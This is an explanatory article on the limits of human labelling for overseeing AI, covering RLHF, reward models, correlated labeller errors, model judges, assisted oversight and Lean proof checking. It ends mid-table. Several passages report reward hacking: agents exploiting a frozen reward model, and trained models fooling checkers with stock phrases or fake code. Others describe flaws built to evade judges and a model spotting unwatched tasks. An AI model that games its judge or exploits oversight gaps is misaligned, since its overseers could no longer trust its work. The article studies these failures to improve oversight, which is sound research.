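# Why human labelling of AI outputs stops scaling, and which oversight tasks have no outcome check

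## What human labels are for, and the claim that they run out

Companies that build AI systems pay people, called labellers, to judge what those systems produce. A labeller reads one chatbot answer, or two side by side, and records a judgement, called a label, such as whether an answer is correct or harmful, or which of the two is better. Labellers can be generalists or specialists such as doctors or programmers. Developers use the labels to train and evaluate their models.

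Human labels are useful only if labellers are right often enough. The correct label is the ground truth, and a question can have one even when nobody can tell what it is. Jan Leike, who worked on training from human judgements at DeepMind and OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, argues that reliable labels will run out as models outperform the people judging them. He also argues that for many questions no measurement can replace the missing judgement.

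### From a comparison to a trained model

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, with a numerical reward for doing well. In a video game, the score can be the reward. Most useful work has no score, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used human comparisons instead. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, of a program playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot. They picked the better clip, called it a tie, or declined to compare. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average, and a whole task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time.

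That is far too little feedback to train an agent directly, so the researchers added a second network, the reward model, which learned to predict the contractors' choices. Three processes ran at the same time. The agent acted and tried to maximise its score from the reward model. The software picked pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour and sent them to a contractor. The reward model adjusted its scores to fit all the contractors' choices so far. The contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did, and the reward model scored the rest. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

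A standard formula links scores to choices. If the reward model gives output A the score r_A and output B the score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1, and the formula predicts that a labeller will choose A about 73% of the time. A gap of 3 gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Chess ratings work in much the same way, using the difference between two players' ratings to predict the chance that one beats the other. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the labeller's choice. In the first example, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller picks A and 1.31 if the labeller picks B, so repeated choices of B push the scores together and eventually move B's above A's.

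To allow for mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a contractor answers at random, however obvious the right choice is. This reasonably describes a tired labeller, but not labellers who all make the same mistake. Suppose 70 out of 100 labellers prefer a fluent answer with a wrong drug dose to a clumsy answer with the right one. Under the plain formula, the reward model fits their choices best by scoring the wrong answer about 0.85 higher. Adding a thousand similar labellers would only make that estimate more precise. Such a shared error is called a systematic error, and the main model is then trained towards it.

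Even without a shared mistake, a reward model is only an approximation, and an agent can learn to exploit its errors. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an Atari result in which researchers froze a reward model and trained a new agent against it. The predicted reward rose while the real game score plummeted. The usual remedy is to keep collecting labels during training so that people can mark the exploit down, but this works only if labellers can see that something has gone wrong. The Atari researchers could also check the game's own score, whereas a chatbot's medical advice has no comparable measure.

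By 2023, RLHF was a large part of how OpenAI trained ChatGPT, as Leike explained in Daniel Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. By then, labellers were judging pages of text and code instead of two-second clips. With agents, they judge a trajectory, which is the full sequence of an agent's reasoning, its actions and the results it received. The written log of a trajectory is called a transcript, and nobody can judge a long one in five seconds.

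### Labels outside training

Labels are also used to test finished models. Programs can grade many tasks, but people have to grade others, including fuzzy tasks, which lack clear success criteria and on which reasonable experts may disagree. A May 2026 post, *benchmarking real work*, describes qualitative grading by people as one gold standard for such tasks. It gives the example of asking a software project's maintainers whether they would accept a change that an AI wrote.

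A less familiar use of human labels is to test a method of oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the ability to supervise models reliably in a way that still works once they reach broadly human-level performance. Most proposals have an AI assistant help the person who judges. To test a proposal, the researchers choose a task on which the model beats ordinary people but not specialists. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without the specialists' help, and the specialists mark the result only at the end. This design is called sandwiching because the model's ability on the task falls between that of the two groups.

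The three uses require different things of labellers, so they won't necessarily fail at the same time. Training takes labels in bulk, which in practice means quick verdicts from people a company can hire in large numbers. Those people will fall behind a model before the leading specialists do. Testing a finished model can take as few as several hundred verdicts, and a developer can pay a specialist to spend a day on each. A sandwiching experiment needs someone who is clearly better than the model at the task. Once no such person exists, researchers can still run the experiment on easier tasks, but they have to assume that a method that worked on those also works on the hard one.

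### The claim

Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk from July of that year, boiled the problem down to a yes-or-no question whose ground truth nobody can get at. The answer is "out there somewhere", and people have only proxies for it. He gave three examples:

- Which of two assistant responses is better, or less offensive?
- Is this statement true?
- Did a person come to harm at some point during an agent's long trajectory?

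Most labels answer a yes-or-no question. In an RLHF comparison, the question is whether A is better than B, and for an alarm on a deployed agent, it is whether an action is dangerous. Such questions also give the labeller little information to judge by. Leike and colleagues assumed that judging an outcome is generally easier than producing it, but noted in 2018 that this can fail for yes-or-no questions when the answer comes without an explanation.

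If nobody has the answers, it is hard to know whether a new training method is improving anything. Leike named two established ways to find out. One is the outcome check, which he called outcome-based evaluation, where the researcher runs the code or does the experiment and sees what happens. The other is sandwiching, where the researcher pays someone more expert for better labels than those used in the experiment.

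Leike thinks neither human labels nor outcome checks will scale. At some point there will be nobody left to hire who can give better labels, at any price, and a great many questions have no good outcome check. His example was whether an action is harmful, where he said he would not really want to run an outcome check. He did not explain why, but such a check would mean letting the agent act and then finding out whether anyone got hurt. The checker would also need to know where to look, since the person harmed may never appear in the transcript. Leike's preferred substitute was to plant flaws in outputs, so that at least one version is known to be worse.

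The claim is a forecast. In the same talk, Leike said that people who look at responses from ChatGPT or Claude "can usually tell what's going on". Eighteen months later, in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he still described the work as in "easy mode", because models were not yet really superhuman and researchers could read and understand their outputs. Evan Hubinger, a colleague at Anthropic, agreed in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that nobody had yet faced the crucial problem of overseeing systems smarter than people. Both were talking about the models of early 2026, and such assessments go out of date quickly.

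Two details in *Alignment is not solved* complicate the reassuring part. Leike's team spent a good part of 2025 applying scalable oversight to hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. Their best guess was that extra reasoning by the model doesn't help on the fuzzy tasks they had labels for, which would leave their techniques with nothing to add. Leike also reported that Claude, Anthropic's model, now did most of the team's reading of transcripts. A model that takes over a labeller's work is called a model judge. By Leike's account, people were still able to do the reading when they handed much of it over, so they may have done so for convenience rather than out of necessity. The report doesn't establish which.

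### Why expect a crossing point

In an earlier talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) plotted the difficulty of tasks against AI progress. As AI advances, models can do harder tasks, but the hardest task that people can reliably judge stays the same, because a better model doesn't make an unaided person a better judge. He expected RLHF to start failing around the point where the two lines cross. He gave the example of a model that writes an entire code base, which might contain many subtle bugs. People already miss plenty of bugs in code they write themselves.

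The picture is a sketch with no data and no units on its axes. It puts every task on one scale of difficulty, although a model could easily surpass its labellers in cryptography years before it does so in tone of voice. The flat line also describes people working alone, and scalable oversight aims to raise it. Crossing the line matters for tasks with no outcome that people can check. Chess, by contrast, is easy to supervise, Leike said in an exchange with the audience during the talk, because anyone can see who won, whether or not they understand the strategy.

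### An older worry about time

The first versions of the argument were about the time that careful human judgement takes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) introduces scalable oversight with a robot that cleans an office. The robot should maximise how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so the robot learns from quicker signals, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether any dirt is visible, and it may learn to hide the mess. In this example the user can judge the result reliably but doesn't have time to do so every time, and the proposed remedies are ways to train the robot with only a few careful judgements.

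Two papers from 2018 shifted the concern from the cost of human labels to people's ability to provide them. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sorted tasks by where their training signal comes from. An algorithm can supply the signal for some tasks, such as playing Go, and a person can supply it for others by demonstrating or judging the behaviour. The remaining tasks are "beyond human scale", meaning that a person cannot take in enough of the situation to judge what an agent does. Their examples include economic policy and the security of a large computer network. Results might eventually show how well the agent did, for instance through several years of economic growth figures, but a system that has to wait years for feedback learns very slowly.

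Leike and colleagues listed several reasons a person may be unable to judge an outcome. The material may be extremely technical, like machine code, or highly complex, like a corporate network. It may have too many dimensions to grasp, like a neural network's internal activity. Its effects may also come late, as when someone releases a new gene into an ecosystem. More labellers would not help much with any of these. Leike and colleagues proposed training assistants on easier judging tasks, using them to help people with harder ones, and repeating the step.

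In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, a way for researchers to study the worry on existing models. In her example, which Bowman and colleagues use to illustrate it, people with no medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version a year later, with exam and reading questions that already had answer keys.

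Later surveys treat the two worries separately. *AI Alignment* (2023) lists the high cost of frequent human evaluation separately from the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes mistakes from haste or inattention as tractable, but the inability to judge difficult tasks as fundamental, because people can give poor feedback even with perfect information and plenty of time. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) adds the idea of a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, on which human judgement is wrong in a consistent direction and not merely noisy. It raises the concern that training pressure will leave mainly the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch.

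### Four claims inside one

"Human labels stop scaling" bundles together several statements that could be true or false separately.

- Experts become less accurate than models. On a given task, the best available labeller is right less often than the model under review. Researchers can test this by collecting verdicts from both on questions whose answers come to light later.
- Better experts cannot be bought. A developer offers more money and more time, and the labels do not improve. Evidence against this would be well-paid specialists who go on catching errors that cheaper labellers miss.
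- Volume outgrows readers. In the Filan interview Leike imagined an AI workforce equivalent to millions of people and said there would be no way to look at all of its work. This could happen even if labellers never made a mistake.
- Outcomes cannot fill the gap. For some important questions, no affordable and acceptable observation settles the label.

When there are too many outputs to read, a team can read a random sample, which works for common faults but is likely to miss rare ones. If an agent causes a serious harm once in 100,000 trajectories, a team that reads 1,000 of them at random has about a 1% chance of seeing a case.

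The claim about outcomes matters most, because the problems the other three describe do little damage where a good outcome check exists, as in chess. The lack of an outcome check also limits how well researchers can measure expert accuracy. To show that experts have fallen behind a model, a researcher needs to know the right answers, which are easiest to get on tasks with an outcome check. If the question is whether an agent's work harmed someone, a researcher who wants to score the labellers doesn't know the right answer either.

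## Theoretical arguments about what a less capable judge can supply

Labellers who are often wrong can still be useful if their mistakes are independent. If three labellers each independently get a yes-or-no question right 70% of the time, the majority is right when all three are right (0.7³ = 34.3%) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%), a total of 78.4%. With eleven such labellers the majority is right 92% of the time, and with 101 it is almost never wrong. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that it assumes each voter is right more than half the time and that the voters' errors are independent.

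The second assumption rarely holds. Even labellers who never speak to each other read the same evidence, have similar training and follow the same guidelines, so anything that misleads one of them will probably mislead others. Suppose that 80% of questions are ordinary and each labeller gets 85% of those right, while 20% are misleading and each labeller gets only 10% of those right. Average accuracy is still 70%, but three labellers now reach only about 76%. No panel of any size gets past 80%, because large panels get almost every misleading question wrong. Aksu (2026) proves more generally, in *Odds Law*, that a shared cause of error sets a minimum on a panel's error rate exactly when it can push the panel's members below even odds of being right.

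Panels of AI models have the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models, and those that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) models these shared errors using votes from 28 language models on four tasks, and finds that the best voting rule depends on which kind of mistake is worse. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, reports that nine leading model judges were worth about two independent votes.

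### The same judge on harder tasks

A judge can become less useful as tasks get harder, even if its skill stays the same. Suppose half of a model's answers are good, and the judge accepts 95% of the good ones and 10% of the flawed ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 475 good and 50 flawed, so 9.5% of the accepted answers are flawed. On a harder task, suppose only 10% of the answers are good, and the judge still accepts 95% of those but also accepts 40% of the flawed answers because their flaws are subtler. Out of 1,000 answers, it now accepts 95 good and 360 flawed, so 79% of the accepted answers are flawed.

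Two things changed between those cases, and the table separates them. In every row the judge accepts 95% of good answers.

| Share of answers that are good | Share of flawed answers accepted | Flawed share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 40% | 30% |
| 10% | 10% | 49% |
| 10% | 40% | 79% |
| 90% | 40% | 4.5% |

Aksu gives the rule behind these figures:

odds that an accepted answer is good = odds before judging × (share of good answers accepted ÷ share of flawed answers accepted)

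In the easy case, the odds of a good answer rise from even to 9.5 to 1. In the hard case, they start at 1 to 9 and the judge multiplies them by only 2.4, which leaves about one good answer for every four flawed ones.

The last row of the table shows that a judge's decline doesn't necessarily make the accepted answers worse. If a model improves and the task stays the same, more of its answers are good, so the share of accepted answers that are flawed can fall even though the judge misses a much larger share of the flaws. The 79% figure depends on the assumption that people use better models for harder work, so the share of good answers falls while the flaws get subtler.

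There is some evidence for both parts of this. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers to about 4,400 problems with known solutions. A given judge had more trouble detecting errors by stronger models. On harder problems, the judges accepted fewer of the correct answers, so the 95% would fall too, but they were not consistently worse at rejecting wrong answers. Their success at rejecting wrong answers depended mostly on the strength of the model being judged. Gupta and Joshi cite a more drastic case, in which a judge without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers at first and only 17% once the model producing them had become stronger.

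One remedy is to add checks. If their errors are independent, each one again multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is good. Six checks as weak as the one in the hard case would raise the share of good answers from 10% to about 95%, but would also reject a quarter of the good ones. A second judge that misses the same flaws as the first adds nothing. Asking the model for more attempts doesn't fix missed flaws either. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied systems that keep generating programs until one passes the tests. Extra attempts cannot lower the chance that a passing program is wrong, so accuracy has a ceiling however much computing power is used. The best number of attempts was often below ten.

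### Why training leaves the errors that the judge misses

The argument so far has assumed that the model's behaviour does not depend on the judge, but training changes that behaviour in response to the judge's verdicts. For example, 60% of a model's answers might be good, 30% might contain flaws that the judge catches, and 10% might contain flaws that the judge misses. Training makes rejected answers rarer. If it eliminates them and leaves the ratio of the other two groups unchanged, about 86% of answers will be good and 14% will be flawed. This is a large improvement, but the judge will miss all the remaining flaws, and its approval rate will have risen from 70% to 100%.

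This problem can get worse during training. If a flaw that the judge misses is easier to produce than a good answer, the model earns reward more reliably by producing the flaw, so training pushes it that way. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone.

Random errors behave quite differently. Gupta and Joshi describe a theoretical result in which random errors slow learning by a factor

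J = 1 − (share of flawed answers accepted) − (share of good answers rejected)

For the judge in the hard case, J is 1 − 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.55, so the model would learn at just over half the normal speed but still reach the same result. In practice, the effect is less predictable, though some models tolerate a surprising number of wrong rewards. One model scored 72% on a mathematics test after researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of its training questions, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. Another model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

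*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) directly compared random and systematic errors. The researchers trained small models to add and subtract decimals, using a checker that had the right answers but made errors they had deliberately introduced. Moderate random errors delayed learning but left final accuracy about the same. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format had the same effect, since the model learned to avoid that format. Accepting flawed answers did more damage. When the checker accepted anything close to the right number, it was soon approving nearly every wrong answer, and learning stalled. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64%, compared with about 86% under a correct checker. When the word was "python" instead, accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model began writing imitation code and making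 up the result.

The checker's initial error rate did not predict how training turned out. Accepting near misses on one side of the right answer could cause collapse, while accepting them on both sides, which is strictly more error, caused only a plateau. The outcome depended on whether the model came across the trigger and how much better it did by using it. The model did not exploit a keyword that worked only half the time. Developers usually measure human labellers on a fixed set of outputs before training starts, so a low error rate on that set is weaker reassurance than it looks.

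Similar things happen when nobody plants the error. Gupta and Joshi report a model judge that tended to accept answers opening with phrases typical of careful reasoning. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". A flawed check doesn't always do harm, though. One set of leaky software tests raised the training reward by about eight points but left accuracy on separate tests almost unchanged.

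These are all automatic checkers on problems with known answers, and a paid labeller would not approve an empty answer. The arithmetic still applies to people, because it requires only that the judge miss some flaws. It doesn't show how many flaws a person would miss, or whether a model would find them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* raises the same concern about people, but measuring the size of the effect requires experiments with human judges.

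### Judging is often easier than producing

The main reply is that a judge doesn't need to be as capable as the model. In a 2023 talk, Leike called it a very general principle that evaluation is easier than generation, which he and his colleagues had assumed in 2018. A programmer who would never have found a bug can confirm it once someone points to the line and gives an input that triggers it. It is easier to tell who won a match, in sports or chess, than to win it. A shopper can choose a smartphone without being able to build one. Computer science has a formal counterpart in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that NP includes problems that no computer can solve quickly. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives as further examples sudoku and Instagram, which took engineers years to write but whose website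 can be checked very quickly to see if it works.

Leike agreed with an audience member that there are exceptions to the principle that evaluation is easier than generation, and named two from cryptography. Encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than working out whether a scribble is your signature. Another listener objected that digital signatures go the other way, because anyone can verify one but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. Leike thought exceptions matter only if they turn up in the tasks people care about, and that the principle holds for academic research, including AI alignment research. If good ideas were as hard to recognise as to invent, researchers could never convince each other, and everyone would have to come up with every idea independently. The argument is fair for good ideas but applies less to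 bad ideas that look good. Leike himself pointed out that a model rewarded for convincing proposals might write convincing proposals with a fundamental flaw.

The examples also differ in what the judge has to establish. Confirming that a particular line contains a bug means checking one thing, but confirming that a program has no bugs means ruling out every possible one, which a single observation usually can't do. Instagram's visitors can see that photos load, but not whether the site leaks passwords. Similarly, one case is enough to show that an agent's work harmed someone, but an overseer who wants to approve the work has to establish that nobody came to harm.

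A less capable judge can check more work by asking for supporting evidence along with the answer. For example, a person given only the product of two large primes may find it practically impossible to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors, but can check this quickly if also given the factors. Rejecting work that comes without the evidence needed to check it is therefore sensible where such evidence exists, as with mathematical proofs. Where it doesn't exist, a judge who follows this policy has to refuse useful work.

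Mathematics offers some support for Leike's principle. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to open-ended problems in frontier mathematics, one step at a time, and compared their verdicts with those of human annotators. On all but a few problems, the models judged steps correctly more often than they had written them correctly. A model that approved every step would only have matched its own success rate at writing them, so the models needed some ability to find errors. But the study compares each model with itself, and the worry is about judges who are weaker than the model they are judging.

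In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the AI alignment theorist John Wentworth tries to trace his disagreements with Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, to a single source. His best guess is that Christiano thinks verifying solutions is generally easy. If it is, delegating work to AI is viable in some deep sense. Wentworth says that when he adopts this assumption, his other views mostly match Christiano's.

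### Judging with assistants

The 2018 plan to train assistants in steps relies on this principle. In his talk, Leike described it as a series of levels. Level one consists of tasks that people can reliably judge on their own. Level two adds tasks they can judge with help from an AI assistant trained only on level-one tasks. The code base from the 2023 talk might belong here, since a programmer can confirm each bug the assistant reports. On level three, people use a level-two assistant, whose work they could not judge alone but can judge with a level-one assistant. Higher levels follow the same pattern.

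The scheme assumes a very capable assistant. A code base is on level two only if the assistant finds every bug that matters. The programmer can confirm each reported bug but cannot confirm that none were missed. If the assistant has an independent 90% chance of catching each bug, it has only about a 12% chance of catching all of 20. Even a single report can be hard to check, because showing that a bug is real may take a complicated test case, and the programmer might need another assistant to look for mistakes in it.

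Leike said the scheme runs into difficulty very quickly because the assistant has to do things that people cannot judge directly. People then need to know which tasks they can trust it with, which means knowing each task's level, and Leike didn't know how they would work that out. A model might be better at this than its overseers. It could recognise a level-four task in level-three training and conclude that it was free to do what it liked. Leike also guessed that human institutions already judge higher-level tasks less well, citing economic policy, where it's unclear whether anyone has a good system for telling what works.

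He still thought the scheme was worth building, for two reasons. First, level two might be enough for a great deal of alignment research, since it covers any proposal whose flaws people could confirm once somebody pointed them out. Second, even if some tasks are not on any level, research done on the lower levels might produce a technique that works for them.

In the discussion, an audience member explained a more encouraging precedent from mathematics. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a much more powerful prover, choosing some of the questions at random. Around 1990, computer scientists showed that this lets the verifier check a very large class of claims, such as whether White can force a win in chess, without knowing the winning moves. A prover who lies has to tell bigger and bigger lies until the verifier catches one. The audience member had tried to find an equivalent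 for overseeing AI but hadn't managed it, because the method translates the claim into equations about polynomials, and nobody knows how to do that for "this plan is safe".

### How many true labels a weaker judge can save

Developers could also correct statistically for a model judge's mistakes. They would collect many cheap labels from the judge, then buy a small number of true labels from experts to measure how far off the judge is. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on what this can achieve.

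The setting is the evaluation of a finished model. Each answer has a true score of 1 or 0, for right or wrong, safe or unsafe, better or worse than a rival's, and the judge also scores it 1 or 0. The aim is to estimate the model's average true score from a random sample of answers. The standard correction takes the judge's average score over a large sample and adds the average difference between the true scores and the judge's scores in a small sample that experts have also labelled. If the judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers, and its pass rate is 12 percentage points higher than the experts' on a sample of 200, the corrected estimate is 68%. The correction removes the judge's bias on average, but its precision depends heavily on those 200 expert labels.

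How much the judge helps depends on the correlation ρ between its scores and the true ones. With an unlimited supply of the judge's labels, the best possible method is worth multiplying the number of true labels by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

The main theorem shows that if a judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the model under evaluation answers correctly, then ρ² is at most one half and the multiplier is at most 2. A developer who needed 1,000 true labels without the judge still needs at least 500 with it.

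For example, suppose the model is right on 90% of questions, and the judge's verdict on its answers is also right 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong, and the judge makes 100 mistakes. The judge helps most if it flags all the wrong answers and its 100 mistakes are all false alarms. Half of its 200 flags are then false, and the multiplier is 1.8. If the judge instead misses 50 wrong answers and raises 50 false alarms, the multiplier is only about 1.25. As the model improves, the errors that the developer is trying to count become rarer, and a judge that makes at least as many errors of its own makes them hard to count.

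A high agreement rate can be nearly worthless as evidence for a model judge, though developers often cite it. If a model is right 95% of the time, a judge that approves every answer agrees with the truth 95% of the time but gives the developer no information about which answers are wrong. Dorner and colleagues show that uncorrected judge scores can even rank models in the wrong order. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each gets right everything the judge gets right, plus some more. The judge marks those extra correct answers as wrong, so the best model ranks last.

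In the experiments, the gain stayed below two, often well below, on a multiple-choice knowledge test and on chatbot comparisons that experts had labelled. The main exception was when leading models judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the gain a little, to slightly above two for a model about 5% less accurate than the judge.

The theorem assumes that the judge is no better at judging than the model is at answering, an assumption that fails if evaluation is easier than generation. For a judge that makes a fraction ε of the model's mistakes, the limit becomes 2/ε, at least for the standard correction. A judge that makes one tenth of the mistakes could therefore provide up to twenty times as many effective labels, so the gain can be large where evaluation is much easier than generation. Where there is plenty of data, developers could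 train a specialised judge to reach that accuracy. Choosing which answers to send to experts, instead of sampling uniformly, might also beat the limit, although one such method rarely gained more than a factor of two in the paper's tests.

The result covers average scores, so it doesn't show that a weak judge is useless for training or for spotting a single dangerous action. It applies to people as well as models. If crowdworkers' majority verdict is less accurate than the model, their labels are worth little compared with true ones. The result also assumes that the developer can buy some true labels. If Leike is right that nobody can supply them for some questions at any price, then on those questions the developer has no true labels for the judge to double.

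### A question of price

Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on tasks beyond human scale, thinks discussions of scalable oversight focus too much on actions that people could never understand. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, he argues that the more central case is a large number of actions, each of which people could understand given enough time. A project has to decide how much human time it can spend per action. Oversight methods should produce better judgements in the same time, or equally good judgements in less.

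In an invented example, a company with 100,000 hours of expert time can spend 36 seconds on each of ten million actions, or ten hours on each label if training needs only 10,000. Shlegeris therefore asks how many labels very capable models will need. If larger models learn more from each label, the best approach may be to buy far fewer labels and pay far more for each. Researchers could then label a few cases themselves, slowly and at some expense. Shlegeris treats delay as a separate problem from a shortage of labels, since an agent may have to wait while someone reviews a risky step.

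He grants that the distinction disappears for sufficiently subtle actions, where a proper review would cost more than the whole AI project. But he expects much of the risk to come from early models that aren't much smarter than people. It seems implausible to him that one of these models could take a dangerous action that would survive scrutiny by the entire project.

One commenter asked what it would mean to understand a single action, such as a left turn in a maze, apart from the plan it belongs to. The reply gave the example of an AI that submits a change to a program. The reviewer needs to know how good the change is and whether it introduces a vulnerability, and can find out by reading the tests and the agent's trajectory, without knowing what the best change would have been. Another commenter agreed with the quantitative picture but argued that obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments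 with a flaw nobody can locate, bring back a problem that more hours may not solve.

Shlegeris's picture fits best where labellers make mistakes because they are in a hurry. Giving them ten hours instead of 36 seconds will remove many of those mistakes, including ones all the labellers share, but it won't do much to correct a false belief that the whole profession holds. He suggests measuring how the quality of oversight changes with the resources used, for example when people check code for hidden backdoors. This would show whether quality levels off or keeps rising as resources increase. If it levels off below the accuracy developers need, the threshold view is right for that task.

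### Doubts about the research

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, questions whether people should be researching how to oversee superhuman work at all. In *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, he says nobody should be trying to build an AI that runs a company, a common motivating example for this research. He thinks developers should aim for simpler behaviour that people feel able to judge competently, either unaided or with conventional tools, and that there should be broad agreement against anything more ambitious. To him, the oversight research looks mostly like research on making AI more capable.

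A commenter replied that a system smart enough to run a company is dangerous whether or not anyone gives it the job. The commenter argued that if developers keep building smarter models, training them only on tasks where feedback comes from the world, the models will get better at predicting and manipulating whatever they can observe. The commenter preferred a norm against building such models. Krueger answered that the two norms don't conflict and would probably succeed or fail together. He also thought the training method matters, because models may not become agents for a long time if developers don't train them to act as agents. Someone else doubted this, because a few lines of software can turn a model that only answers questions into one that acts.

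One commenter sided with Krueger, arguing that alignment researchers need not help train superhuman models because companies will have every incentive to find ways to do it themselves. Another pointed out that Krueger's own preference, training simple behaviour with fewer labels, would also advance capabilities. Krueger largely accepted this and said the norm should be to do less ambitious things properly.

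In a later addition to the post, he wrote that his main objection was instead a "chicken-and-egg" problem. The argument that a system is safe depends on the safety of the assistant that helped people judge it, and nobody has yet shown how to build a safe assistant. Leike's levels do start with an assistant trained only on tasks that people can judge alone. But people then use that assistant on tasks they cannot judge alone, and its good record on the easier tasks is evidence, but no guarantee, that it will behave well on the harder ones. The gap is smaller for an assistant that reports bugs, because people can confirm each report, though they still have to trust it when it reports none.

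Krueger does see one use for assisted judgement, as a second filter. Developers would deploy a system only if unaided people and people with an assistant both concluded that it was safe. How much this helps depends again on whether the two groups make the same mistakes. Suppose unaided people approve 40% of unsafe systems and assisted people approve 10%. If their errors are independent, 4% of unsafe systems pass both filters. If every unsafe system that fools the assisted group also fools the unaided one, 10% pass, the same as with assisted judgement alone.

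## Which tasks have an outcome check, which lack one, and why

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long, so a person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and Mathlib is its main library of mathematics.

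A formal proof can be checked without anyone reading it. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one with every step checked, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are usually too many steps to check by hand, so a computer does it. Nobody could have read the Riemann proof in a day, but one independently written checker accepted all of it in 27 minutes and 42 seconds, according to a report in the Chinese technology press, 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026). The result doesn't depend on whether the person running the checker is as good at mathematics as the proof's author, human or AI.

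### What the checker leaves to people

Lean can verify that a proof proves a particular formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they intended. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the blog Xena, sets out four questions to ask about a Lean proof, especially one written by an AI. The first is whether the formal statement matches the informal one.

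His example is a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Lean version looks right but is false, because it allows the numbers to be zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. This mistake is fairly harmless, because Lean will not accept a proof of a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous. If someone accidentally adds a condition that no numbers can meet, the statement becomes trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof that has nothing to do with Fermat's theorem.

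For the Riemann hypothesis, people had done this part of the work in advance. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports a project that had added a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. The statement predates Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

Other theorems take more work to state. The company Axiom recently announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional entries on the list. He thinks the strongest evidence by far that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is good evidence that the list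 leaves nothing out, since an incomplete list would make the theorem false, but it is weaker evidence that no definition is loose enough to let in groups that don't belong.

OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard writes that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knows only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so.

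The remaining checks on the Riemann proof were mostly mechanical. Dozens of people compiled the code and got identical files. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib. Lean's official checker has had a bug that could have let a false proof through, so the communities also ran several checkers written by other people. These checks establish that the proof is correct, but mathematicians still have to judge whether its ideas are important and whether it is a good proof to learn from.

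### Five reasons for a missing check

Few of the questions labellers answer can be settled this way. The table groups the rest by the reason they can't be.

| What stands in the way | Example | What people use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Letting the outcome happen is unacceptable | Would this model take over a company's servers if it had the chance? | Simulations, tests on weaker models |
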